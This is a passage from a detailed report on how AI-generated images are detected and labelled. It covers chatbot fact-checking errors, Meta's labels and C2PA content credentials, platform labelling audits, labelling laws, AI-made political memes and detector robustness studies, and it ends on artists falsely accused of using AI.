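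Grok made the mistake in 13 of the 14 entries about fakes, while ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made it in four. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the trial, made it in one. This gives some support to Google's objection that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for software developers. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested it, though Full Fact had already published its findings by then.

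OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. A chatbot that receives only a link may never examine the picture, in which case it cannot look for a watermark. But ordinary users also paste links, so the trial may still fairly represent the answers they get. X did not reply.

A newer model may be much better at the visual part of the task. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, the two leading models from July 2026 separated real faces from AI-generated ones better than young adults did. But many of Full Fact's questions required knowing where and when a scene was filmed. ChatGPT and Grok, for example, misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv. Better visual detection or a watermark would not have corrected that error, because the footage was real.

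An earlier Full Fact investigation, *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), found that Google's AI summaries of image searches had similarly failed to recognise at least ten misleading clips, including videos that people had wrongly linked to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

Some chatbots corrected themselves once Full Fact's articles were available, often citing them. All the chatbots that had accepted the Ryanair picture later gave the right answer, but two Gemini models kept accepting an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission. Chatbots that repeat fact-checkers' findings can be useful a day later, but they have no findings to draw on in the first hours, when a new picture spreads fastest. Network Rail, for instance, had to decide in those hours whether to stop the trains.

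## Meta's AI labels on Facebook and Instagram

A watermark reader helps only people who think to check a picture. Since May 2024, Meta has labelled pictures on Facebook and Instagram that it recognises as AI-made, so that people see the label as they scroll. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the label more than a trillion times, on over 330 million posts, videos and stories, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025).

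Meta's labelling policy began with a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip didn't break Meta's rule, which covered only AI alterations. It recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead, instead of removing it. Meta adopted labels but attached them to any image whose file indicated AI use, whether or not it could mislead.

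### What content credentials record

Meta's systems apply most of these labels by reading information that other software has stored in the file. The most detailed kind is content credentials. When a program that supports the C2PA standard saves a picture, it adds a manifest, a block of data that lists what happened to the picture. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) shows part of the manifest for a photograph edited with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with AI-generated pixels. The manifest lists the actions that created and modified the file, names Adobe's image generator, Firefly, as the software, and gives a "digital source type", a standard term for how a picture was made. These terms come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, which has separate terms for pictures generated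 entirely by a model and pictures partly changed by one.

The program then calculates a hash of the picture data and includes it in the record. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel changes. The program signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate naming the signer. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the record since, one of the checks fails. When another program that supports the standard edits the picture, it adds its own manifest and can keep the earlier ones as a history.

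A valid signature is good evidence of who wrote the record and that nobody has changed it. A photographer can still stage an event and take signed pictures of it, so the signature is no evidence that the scene was genuine.

The record is also easy to lose because it is stored beside the pixels in the file. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and a program that doesn't support the standard may drop it when saving a copy. PetaPixel's tester posted an image from Meta's own generator to Instagram, which labelled it. Instagram didn't label a screenshot of the same image, even though Meta's visible mark was still in the corner. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) found that pasting a retouched photograph into a new Photoshop document also removed the label. Watermarks such as SynthID and Meta's Content Seal are more likely to survive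 because they are in the pixels.

### A speck of dust

In spring 2024 Meta used a single label, "Made with AI", for every picture in which it detected the use of AI. In June a PetaPixel tester uploaded several pictures to find out what triggered the label.

| Picture uploaded | What the AI tool did | "Made with AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Film photograph of a beach, one speck removed with Generative Fill | Replaced a tiny area | Yes |
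| Photograph of a dog at a desk, edited with Generative Fill | Turned the dog into a kitten | Yes |
| Photograph of a temple, enlarged with Generative Expand | Invented scenery around the edges | Yes |
| Street scene edited with Lightroom's Generative Remove | Removed a lamppost and filled the gap | No |
| Photograph edited with Photoshop's Sky Replacement | Swapped the sky | No |
| Images from OpenAI's DALL-E and from Firefly | Made the whole picture | Yes |
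| Image from the online version of Stable Diffusion | Made the whole picture | No |

Meta's label depended on the record in the file and had little to do with how much of the picture AI had made. Removing the speck with Photoshop's older healing brush would have given the same result without a label. Generative Remove also uses Firefly, but at the time it wrote no C2PA record. Adobe told PetaPixel that the tool was still in early access and would attach content credentials once it was finished. The same edit made with Generative Remove could therefore get a label after that update, but not before it.

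### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Photographers had started complaining in May. Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, why a real photograph of Mount Fuji carried the label. The label also appeared on photographs that Eric Paré, who makes pictures by moving lights during long exposures, took on the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia, even though he also posted a photograph of the back of the camera as proof. Paré told PetaPixel, in *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024), that he had used an AI program to remove noise, the grain in photographs taken in low light. Photoshop's own AI noise reduction did not trigger the label in the June tests, so whether a picture was labeled could depend on which program had removed the noise.

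Two cases made the complaints widely known. Instagram labelled a photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders celebrating their victory in the Indian Premier League, a cricket tournament. It also labelled a basketball photograph by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. Lawler reports in *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'* that Souza had taken the photograph on film. Slashdot's *Meta Is Tagging Real Photos As 'Made With AI,' Says Photographers* reports that Souza told TechCrunch Adobe had changed its cropping tool, which he suspected was the cause. Ijaz adds in *Photographers Are Upset, As Meta Messes Up Image Labeling* that creators could not remove the label.

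Mosseri's explanation, in TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*, was "It's just the metadata on the image". People were doing harmless things in Photoshop that technically used AI, and Instagram applied the label based on the metadata. This accurately explains how images got the label, but it doesn't justify the label well. If cropping triggered the label on Souza's photograph, it was a false positive. The beach photograph was edited with AI, so its metadata was correct, but most people who read "Made with AI" would think that the beach didn't exist.

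Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's work on content authenticity, wanted platforms to keep such wording for wholly generated images and to let viewers open the full record for edited ones. Adobe has a commercial interest, because its customers were getting the labels. But content credentials can already record whether an image was wholly generated or edited, and Meta was discarding that information.

Meta accepted part of the criticism. Its spokesperson Kate McLaughlin said it was working with other companies "so our labeling approach matches our intent". Meta's own account, Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, concedes that pictures with minor AI edits got the label and that this surprised many creators. On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was meant to cover pictures made or edited with AI. The change did not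 affect which pictures got a label (PetaPixel, *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024), so Souza's photograph would still have had one.

Meta made a more important change in September 2024. Pictures it recognised as wholly AI-generated kept a visible "AI info" label, but for AI-edited pictures it moved the information to a menu that the viewer has to open. This removed the stigma from the beach photograph, but it also hid the label on the photograph in which a kitten had replaced a dog, because the rule depended on whether the file recorded an edit, not on what the edit changed. The Verge warned at the time, in a report copied by Techyes, that this could make it harder for people to avoid being misled as phones gained convincing editing tools.

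Meta's figures suggest that very few people would open the menu. In October 2024, Instagram recorded over 60 million taps and similar actions on the label in more than a trillion displays, or about one in 17,000. On Facebook, the rate was about one in 15,000. A display is counted whenever the app shows the label, so many viewers may not have noticed it. Still, if so few people tap a visible label, probably almost nobody reads information that has no visible label.

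### AI-generated images without a label

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

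Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. The result depended on the upload device.

Much of the failure occurs because AI image generators record that an image is AI-generated in different parts of the file, and platforms don't all check the same parts. IPTC (2026), whose vocabulary all three toolmakers use, explains that OpenAI and Google put the term for "AI-generated" inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in the ordinary, unsigned part of the file where photographers keep captions and credits. LinkedIn reads the C2PA manifest but not the ordinary field, so it caught everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram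 seems to do the reverse. Pinterest checks both places but could not interpret Google's more complicated version of the manifest. IPTC recommends that every generator write the term in both places, which would take little effort and fix many of these misses.

If Instagram reads only the ordinary field, its 15 labels probably all went to images from Meta's own tools. If those tools made a third of the 105 images, Instagram still missed more than half of the images they made. But DALL-E images did get the label in the June 2024 tests, so Meta may have changed what Instagram reads between the two tests. Anyone with a metadata editor can also delete the term from a fake, or add it to a genuine photograph before reposting it, and the field has no signature that would reveal the change.

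These audits tested labeling under close to ideal conditions. Indicator used generators whose makers had promised to mark their output, and it didn't try to hide that the material was AI-generated. Somebody who wants to deceive can take a screenshot or choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. The audits also tested only AI-generated material, so they don't show how often the platforms label real photographs as AI-generated.

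### The misfires of 2026 and the new penalty

In the weeks before 4 September 2026, Instagram users again reported an "AI Content" label on pictures that they had not made or edited with generative AI, while obvious AI-generated images had none, according to a Verge report summarised in AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)*. Some had only used the background remover in Canva, a design program, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026). The tool cuts a subject out of its surroundings and need not generate any part of the picture.

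Both errors could come from relying on notes in files. A system that does this will label a harmless edit if the program left a note, and miss a complete fake if the note is gone. But gen-ai.news also suggests that Meta may be using a detection model that is too broad, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The evidence is individual complaints, which can't be used to estimate an error rate. Some of the users may also have used a tool without knowing that it records AI use.

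On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would also limit the reach of realistic AI-generated images, video and audio posted without a label. Until then, a wrong label had mainly harmed photographers' reputations. Meta will also stop recommending repeat offenders to new people, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Meta had previously required creators to label realistic video and audio but not images. The rule exempts minor AI edits and plainly stylised material such as cartoons.

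Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. Photographers have some new protection. Instagram now warns creators before they publish if a file contains a signal of AI use, and lets them ask for a review afterwards (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*).

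However, a creator can restore a penalized post's reach either by winning a review or by declaring that the post is AI-generated, and Instagram says the label itself doesn't reduce visibility. This gives a photographer who has been wrongly flagged and wants the picture seen right away a reason to label it falsely. Viewers are then told, apparently by the photographer, that a real event is artificial.

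### What a label does to belief

"AI info" describes how a picture was made. Two other Meta labels, "High Risk" (for digitally altered material of any kind) and "High Risk AI", warn viewers of deception. They apply only to content that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and only Meta's in-house policy teams can add them, after a person has looked at the post.

*AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), an Oversight Board decision, suggests that Meta may seldom label AI-generated content in time. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, and Meta's software put it in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta could not label it automatically because its systems recognised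 AI content only in still images. Its policy team first looked at the video after the Board had taken up the case, and by then thought it was too late for a label to matter. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied a "High Risk AI" label and recommended using such labels far more often.

Software can label millions of pictures a day with how they were made, but such a label is a poor guide to whether a picture misleads. The looped Biden clip would not have received one, though the beach photograph did. Viewers care about whether a picture misleads, so a warning is more useful to them, but somebody has to find out what really happened before adding one.

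A label more specific than "AI info" could help when only part of an image has been edited. In April 2026 the Scottish National Party and its leader, John Swinney, posted a photograph of Swinney and supporters below a digital billboard. Some signs had garbled writing and several bodies seemed to merge, and at least two dozen people asked whether AI had made the image. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026) found agency photographs of nearly the same scene with clear signs and a darker billboard. The party said that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real". It didn't say whether it had used AI. If it had, an "AI info" label would have been accurate but would have strengthened the false suspicion that the crowd was invented. A note that the party had brightened the billboard would have been more useful,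 and a content credential can include one.

Labels can also make people doubt true material. In experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, a general warning about deepfakes made people doubt real recordings. A label on one photograph is more specific, so it may do more damage when it is wrong, though a short tag is also easier to overlook than a sentence people have been asked to read.

Unlabelled images raise the opposite worry. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* (2026) argues that honest creators declare their AI images and deceivers don't, so viewers who learn to look for the label will trust the deceptive images. The article offers no data, but a calculation shows how little a missing label should reassure viewers. Suppose 5% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform never labels a real one. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, the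 chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated falls only from 5% to 4.3%. At LinkedIn's 67%, it falls to 1.7%. Both results are too low, because the calculation assumes that every AI-generated image came from the cooperative tools that Indicator used.

A low detection rate also makes wrong labels a larger share of all labels. If Instagram labelled 14% of the AI-generated images in that feed and 1% of the real ones, only 42% of its labels would be on AI-generated images.

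Whether partial labelling is worse than none, as gen-ai.news also claims, depends on how viewers interpret a missing label. Partial labelling leaves viewers worse off if they take a missing label as proof that a picture is real, but those who ignore missing labels still benefit from the correct ones. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that incomplete labelling may have unexpected consequences for trust online.

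### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is narrower than the EBU guide for journalists suggests. The guide describes the Act as requiring a label on all AI-generated or modified content since 2 August 2026. The marking duty described earlier applies to companies that provide generators, and it exempts standard editing. Separately, anyone who uses AI professionally to make or alter a deepfake must tell viewers. The Act defines a deepfake as material that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them, and people who post for purely personal reasons are exempt. Article 50 doesn't itself oblige a social network to label what its users upload, and it provides no remedy for a photographer whose real picture gets a label.

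China requires platforms to do more of the work. Under its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, generators add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one to the content. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers if it identifies a picture as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must tell viewers that the picture may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of generation, it must tell them that the picture is suspected of being AI-generated. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. This graded wording suits uncertain evidence better than Meta's single label, because a photographer whose picture triggers a detector at least avoids a flat statement that AI made it, though this helps only if viewers notice the difference between "suspected"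 and "is".

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. As amended in 2025, it requires them to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they create or alter, offer users a visible one and provide a free checking tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in uploaded files and show users when it reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content. They must not knowingly strip that data out. A photograph with one speck removed should not count as substantially altered, but a platform can make that distinction only if the editing program has recorded it.

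David Evan Harris, who helped write the Californian law, told Indicator that its second audit showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Legal duties could well fix the failures caused by platforms ignoring one another's notes, but they will do much less about screenshots, since a platform has no duty to show a record that the file no longer contains.

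## The girl with the puppy: AI images shared as memes

Labels, watermarks and trained detectors are meant to show whether AI made a picture. But people who share a meme often care more about its point, and some keep it up after learning that it is AI-generated. This happened in October 2024 with a picture of a crying girl in a life jacket, holding a wet puppy in a boat on floodwater. It spread soon after Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 200 people in the south-eastern United States. Some posts of it on X got millions of views, according to *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election* (Huo, 2024).

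### How people recognised the picture

The best evidence came from comparing copies. PolitiFact found three versions of the scene. In one, the girl wore a blue or purple shirt and the puppy had dark markings around its ears and snout. In another, the shirt was black and the markings were gone. The third had a different boat and a sleeveless shirt. Photographs of a real rescue would show the same shirt, puppy and boat. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, also found no news coverage of the child.

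The pictures had visible flaws too. In *Viral Images of Girl and Puppy in Hurricane Recovery Are AI-Generated*, Gattuso reports that Hany Farid noticed that the reflector on the life jacket differed between two versions and that the slats on the boat's floor broke the rules of perspective. Olga Robinson of the BBC pointed out a disappearing boat and a man in the background who seemed to be missing a limb. Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024) adds that the girl's left hand had just four fingers, a flaw visible only in uncropped copies.

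Hive's detector correctly flagged the picture, scoring it 99.5% likely to be AI-generated. But it later gave 96.9% to the genuine video of Netanyahu in a café, so its score alone would have been weak evidence. Comparing versions of a picture does not depend on how well a generator draws hands, so it should still work on newer pictures, but it fails if a hoaxer posts only one version.

### Whether AI made it and whether it misled

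Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his post after X users added a Community Note. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers up and wrote: "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." She called the picture "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through". 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes people who knew the picture was AI-generated and did not care, because it captured a feeling that was useful to them politically. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, told Huo that people who share such pictures are signalling support for a candidate, much as fans do.

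Kremer's defence would be reasonable if the picture were only a symbol, like a cartoon, but many captions presented it as evidence. One widely followed account claimed that the girl had lost her family in the hurricane, but the girl did not exist. Another post, quoted in Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy*, said that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had spent all its money on relocating illegal immigrants. No detector could have tested that claim, and a real photograph of a flooded child would not have made it true.

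Some AI-generated images mislead almost nobody. About a week later, after Hurricane Milton, X users mocked Kremer with new AI images, including one of an alligator comforting a crying girl in a boat, according to the Daily Dot. A detector that flagged the alligator image as AI-generated would be correct, but the flag wouldn't help anyone.

Most misleading pictures are not AI-generated. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected 66,135 pairs, each made up of an image post on X and a Community Note marking it as misleading. They sorted the images with keywords and an AI model, whose "AI-generated" labels matched a manual check 91% of the time. About 60% of the images were real pictures in a false context, 23% were edited and 16% were AI-generated. Even a perfect detector of AI images would therefore have flagged only about one in six, plus any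 edited with AI.

### What is left as a meme spreads

None of these fact-checkers named the tool that generated the image of the girl and the puppy. Suppose someone makes a similar picture with a tool that adds both a watermark and content credentials, and other people then turn it into a meme.

| Step | The eye | Trained detector | Watermark | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone generates the picture | Sees the whole scene in full detail | Has all the fine traces | Readable | Complete |
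| Someone adds a caption | Loses part of the scene but gains a claim to check | May react to the lettering | Probably readable | Survive only if the program supports them |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Sees much the same | Loses some traces if the size changes | Usually readable | Gone |
| Someone crops it | May lose a flaw near the edge | Has fewer pixels to examine | Weaker, and a heavy crop may destroy it | Gone |
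| A messaging app compresses it | Loses small flaws but can still spot impossible objects | Loses most fine traces | Weaker still | Gone |

When an AI image is shared as a meme, it loses its credentials first. The watermark probably lasts longest, as the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell suggests. Whether people can spot the fake by looking at it depends on which part of the scene remains. For example, anyone who saw only a cropped copy of the girl with the puppy could not have counted her fingers.

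A trained detector's verdict on an image can change as the image is shared. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, tested 17 detection methods on 20,000 screenshots and photographed or scanned documents, half of them AI-generated. None was more than 80% accurate. One detector, DFFreq, initially labelled 99.6% of the real images as real and caught 32.5% of the fakes. After JPEG compression, it labelled every image real. When the researchers added the wavy pattern that appears in photographs of screens, it caught 90.3% of the fakes but also flagged 80.7% of the real images. The same meme could therefore get opposite verdicts depending on whether someone forwarded it or photographed it on a screen.

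Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more text makes detection harder, because letters have sharp edges that hide the traces of AI generation. DFFreq's accuracy fell from 94.3% on the images with the least text to 59.4% on those with a middling amount. But a difference in the mix of real and fake images could explain that fall. If 92% of the first group and 40% of the second were real, DFFreq's overall error rates would produce accuracies of 94.2% and 59.3% even if text had no effect. The figures for four other detectors fit nearly the same mix.

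Comparing only fakes avoids this problem. Among images made with OpenAI's GPT Image-2, the detector FreqNet caught 90.3% of scenes without text but 26.8% of text-heavy images. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% and 37.8%, respectively. Text-heavy fakes are evidently harder to catch, but a screenshot full of text differs greatly from a photograph with one line across the top, so a short caption may reduce detection much less.

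*TextRich* (2026), a similar test, also found that most detectors recognised real text-heavy images as real but missed most of those from GPT Image-2. However, NPR, a detector that compares neighbouring pixels, did well in *TextRich* but caught only 24.7% of the fakes in *TextFake*. Zhang and colleagues had saved every *TextFake* image again as a high-quality JPEG, which may have weakened the pixel patterns that NPR uses.

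### Hundreds of copies of one picture

Karageorgiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, followed four AI-generated pictures as they spread. One was a satirical picture of the Pope, and people had presented the other three as scenes from the Israel-Hamas war. Within three to ten months, the four had turned into 955 different files. In about a quarter of these, people had added text or emojis or put the picture in a meme, a collage or a screenshot.

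The team ran 12 detectors on the copies with a threshold of 0.5. The best, DeFake, had a balanced accuracy of 72.8%, and six scored below 50%. NPR scored about 74% on copies of three of the pictures and 26.8% on copies of the fourth. The real photographs were the same each time, so NPR must have caught at least 93% of the copies of the first three pictures and at most 6% of the copies of the fourth, and wrongly flagged at least 46% of the real photographs. Its verdict on a copy depended mostly on which picture had been copied, so testing more copies of the same picture would have added little.

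Most detectors did worse on copies that appeared later, yet many seemed to do better on memes and other copies with additions. Karageogiou and colleagues suggest that these detectors were reacting to the added lettering or graphics. If so, they would also tend to flag genuine photographs with captions, and someone could try to discredit a real war photograph by adding one.

The researchers raised balanced accuracy by 6.7% on average by searching online for other copies of a picture and using them in the verdict. Fact-checkers can do the same by hand. If one early copy still has a readable watermark, that is good evidence about all the later copies, even those that have lost it.

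### Mixed pictures

A real photograph with AI-generated elements can be more deceptive than a wholly generated one, because much of what a viewer might check is true. On 12 April 2026 Sarah Pochin, a British MP for Reform UK, posted a campaign photograph with supporters who appeared to be white. Within hours, an edited copy was circulating that showed her with a group who appeared to be Asian. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) found nonsense text on the leaflets in the fake and a SynthID watermark, which was evidence that someone had used Google's AI. Pochin's original photograph showed what the editor had changed, as Noem's photograph did for the Levy Armstrong picture.

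The opposite mixture is a chatbot's joke on a familiar template, such as a film still that people have captioned thousands of times. The picture is not AI-generated, so an image detector should pass it, and labelling it as AI-generated would be wrong. If someone has a generator redraw the template with a politician's face, the picture is AI-generated, but few viewers will care, since they already know the scene comes from a film. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Meme Is the Message*, give the example of Donald Trump on a poster in the style of *Back to the Future*.

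### Tests on images as they circulate

Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, built a test set, ITW-SM, from 10,000 images on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. The 5,000 real images came from verified accounts, and the 5,000 AI-generated ones from accounts that openly share AI pictures. The team kept the platforms' compression but removed memes, screenshots and images with heavy text, so ITW-SM is a good test for ordinary social media pictures but doesn't cover memes.

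The team retrained several detectors, changing one part of the method at a time. Adding pictures shared on Twitter and more real photographs to the training data raised RINE's AUC on ITW-SM from 0.835 to 0.982, and SPAI's from 0.789 to 0.981. Examining the most textured part of an image instead of its centre raised DMID's AUC from 0.837 to 0.923. These gains are large, but the test may be easier than a real feed. Verified accounts and AI enthusiasts probably post different kinds of picture, and that difference can raise a detector's score. AUC also doesn't show how many real photographs a detector would flag at a particular threshold.

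Researchers also need to test how social networks' processing of shared images affects detection. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) provides 600,000 images for this, including copies shared through three networks.

Detectors did much worse on images from X's Community Notes than on ITW-SM. Chrysidis and colleagues ran six detectors, without retraining, on 10,866 AI-generated images and as many real ones from misleading posts. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, was the most accurate. It caught 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. Gemma 3 caught 70% but flagged 31% of the real ones, and RINE caught 53% and flagged 31%. If 16% of the images under suspicion are AI-generated, as in the whole collection, only about 42% of GPT-5-mini's flags would be right.

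RINE's catch rate fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025, while false alarms stayed roughly stable for all six detectors. Some of the answers used to score the detectors are uncertain, because note writers often cite AI tools as evidence. Grok accounted for nearly half of the references to a particular AI system in notes on images, and it made many mistakes in Full Fact's trial of chatbots.

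*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) gives instructions for an AI model that judges whether a meme is AI-generated. The model must answer "AI-generated" whenever it is uncertain, which is likely to produce false positives. Most of the signs it has to look for concern the wording and how well it fits the picture, so its verdicts probably depend more on the caption than on the image itself. The instructions also treat text that reads like a template as a sign of AI, which is risky because people make so many memes from templates.

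*RoMemes* (2024) describes a classifier for telling real from fake pictures in Romanian memes. The researchers expected captions to help, since one that begins "This is what he would look like if" suggests an invented picture, but adding the text made the classifier worse. Nobody seems to have published a large test of trained detectors on human-made and AI-generated memes.

### How many there are and how far they travel

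Chang and colleagues analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the American election, posted between April and August 2024. Memes made up about 10% of the posts, and 15.3% of the memes were AI-generated. The AI labels came from OpenAI's detection tool, Provenance, which flagged 5.2% of all the images. Because it flagged so few, it can have mislabelled only a small share of the human-made images, but even a false-positive rate of 2% would make more than a third of its flags wrong.

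*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify images and gave a higher estimate for X, 12.33%. The researchers had checked GPT-4o on art from Midjourney and DALL-E and on artificial faces, but not on memes, so its error rate on political memes is unknown. About 23% of the accounts that shared images shared at least one that GPT-4o classed as AI-generated, but 10% of the accounts shared 80% of these images.

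The political leaning of AI images differed between X and Instagram. Of the 128 X accounts whose AI images spread most, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and the rest had no clear affiliation. On Instagram, AI images were most common in posts supporting Democrats and least common in posts supporting Republicans.

AI generation alone does not seem to make a picture popular. On Instagram, memes got more likes and comments than other posts, while AI-generated images got fewer, though combining the two was associated with some extra engagement. On X, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts in the Community Notes collection as in the collection overall. The X study compares only posts that somebody had called misleading, while the Instagram study compares election images of all kinds.

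Making such pictures has not become harder. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, published in October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle reported a second round of tests of whether six image generators would make fake election pictures. They found that only one company had made real improvements in safety.

### Whether AI memes are funny

AI can write captions that people like. Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, had one group of people caption popular meme pictures alone and another group caption them with help from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote captions by itself. The researchers then asked 98 other people to rate 150 randomly chosen memes from each source.

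On average, GPT-4o's own memes scored higher than the human-written ones for humour, creativity and shareability. The advantage came mainly from memes about work, and people wrote most of the four funniest memes. The human writers were paid volunteers, not experienced meme makers, and had five minutes per picture, so the result probably overstates how well GPT-4o would do against memes people choose to share.

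Wu and colleagues did not ask the raters to say who had made each meme, and AI wrote only the words. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether viewers can tell AI-made memes from human-made ones.

### Do people take memes literally?

If everyone treated memes as jokes or slogans, failing to detect AI in them would do little harm. The alligator picture and Kremer's post support that view, since proof that Kremer's picture was AI-generated did not change her mind. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images drew likes more than replies and reposts, which is consistent with people showing approval without arguing about the facts.

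But some people believed the girl was real. KGW's *Viral images of a crying girl clutching a puppy during Hurricane Helene* describes posts saying that the photographs should win a Pulitzer Prize. Under the fake picture of Pochin, one person commented, "I've just gone off Reform UK after seeing this picture". The account behind the earliest copy that Full Fact found had also altered a photograph of another Reform MP, with a sign welcoming "clueless voters". Regular followers may have recognised the joke, but people who saw the Pochin picture elsewhere lacked that context.

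A meme can also harm the person it depicts even if few viewers would mistake the image for the real person. Taylor Swift cited AI-generated images that showed her endorsing Trump as one reason for announcing her support for Kamala Harris. The art historian Ara Merjian told Huo that a comic-strip drawing of Swift endorsing Trump would not have caused a scandal. The picture had some force because it looked like a photograph, even though it was clearly not Swift on closer inspection.

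No one has counted how many of the people who shared the picture of the girl and the puppy believed it was real, so these cases cannot show how common belief is. They show that some viewers can treat a picture as a slogan while others take it as news. Detection is worthwhile for those who take it as news if it comes early enough, but on X it often comes late. Half of the AI-generated images in the Community Notes collection took more than 11.7 hours to get a first note, compared with 9.4 hours for real pictures in a false context, and raters reached agreement on a note for only about 30% of the posts.

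## Artists and photographers accused of using AI

Unlike many people who share memes, people who buy or judge art usually care whether AI made it, because they value the artist's work as well as the picture. A false positive can therefore damage an artist's income and reputation. In late December 2022 Ben Moran, an illustrator based in Vietnam, posted a fantasy painting called *A Muse in Warzone* on r/Art, a Reddit forum with about 22 million members. Moderators removed it under their rule against AI art and banned Moran.

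A client had commissioned the picture from Moran's studio as a book cover, according to Artnet News. By Moran's account in VICE's *I Don't Believe You*, finishing a colleague's draft took about 100 hours over a month. Moran offered the moderators the Photoshop file, which keeps the parts of a painting on separate layers, whereas a generator normally produces one flat image. A moderator replied "I don't believe you" and said that even if Moran had painted it, the picture was "so obviously an AI-prompted design that it doesn't matter". The moderator advised Moran to find a different style, then blocked further messages for 30 days.

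That reply changed a rule against AI-generated images into one against pictures that look AI-generated, so no file could have shown that Moran's picture complied. The style was also older than the generators, which had learned it from pictures like Moran's.

After the private appeal failed, Moran published the exchange on Twitter, where it spread widely. Another moderator told VICE that outsiders had flooded the forum with abuse, and the moderators closed r/Art to the public for most of a day. This moderator accepted that volunteers sometimes say things in the heat of the moment, but refused to reverse the ban because that would let "online trolls" run the forum.

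### How often artists and software accuse the wrong person

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) measured how often different judges mistake human art for AI, as happened on r/Art. Fifty-three artists gave the researchers 280 works in seven styles, including anime, watercolour and photography. The researchers used software to caption some of these works, then used the captions to make 350 images with five generators, including Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3. They cropped out signatures, which would have identified the human works.

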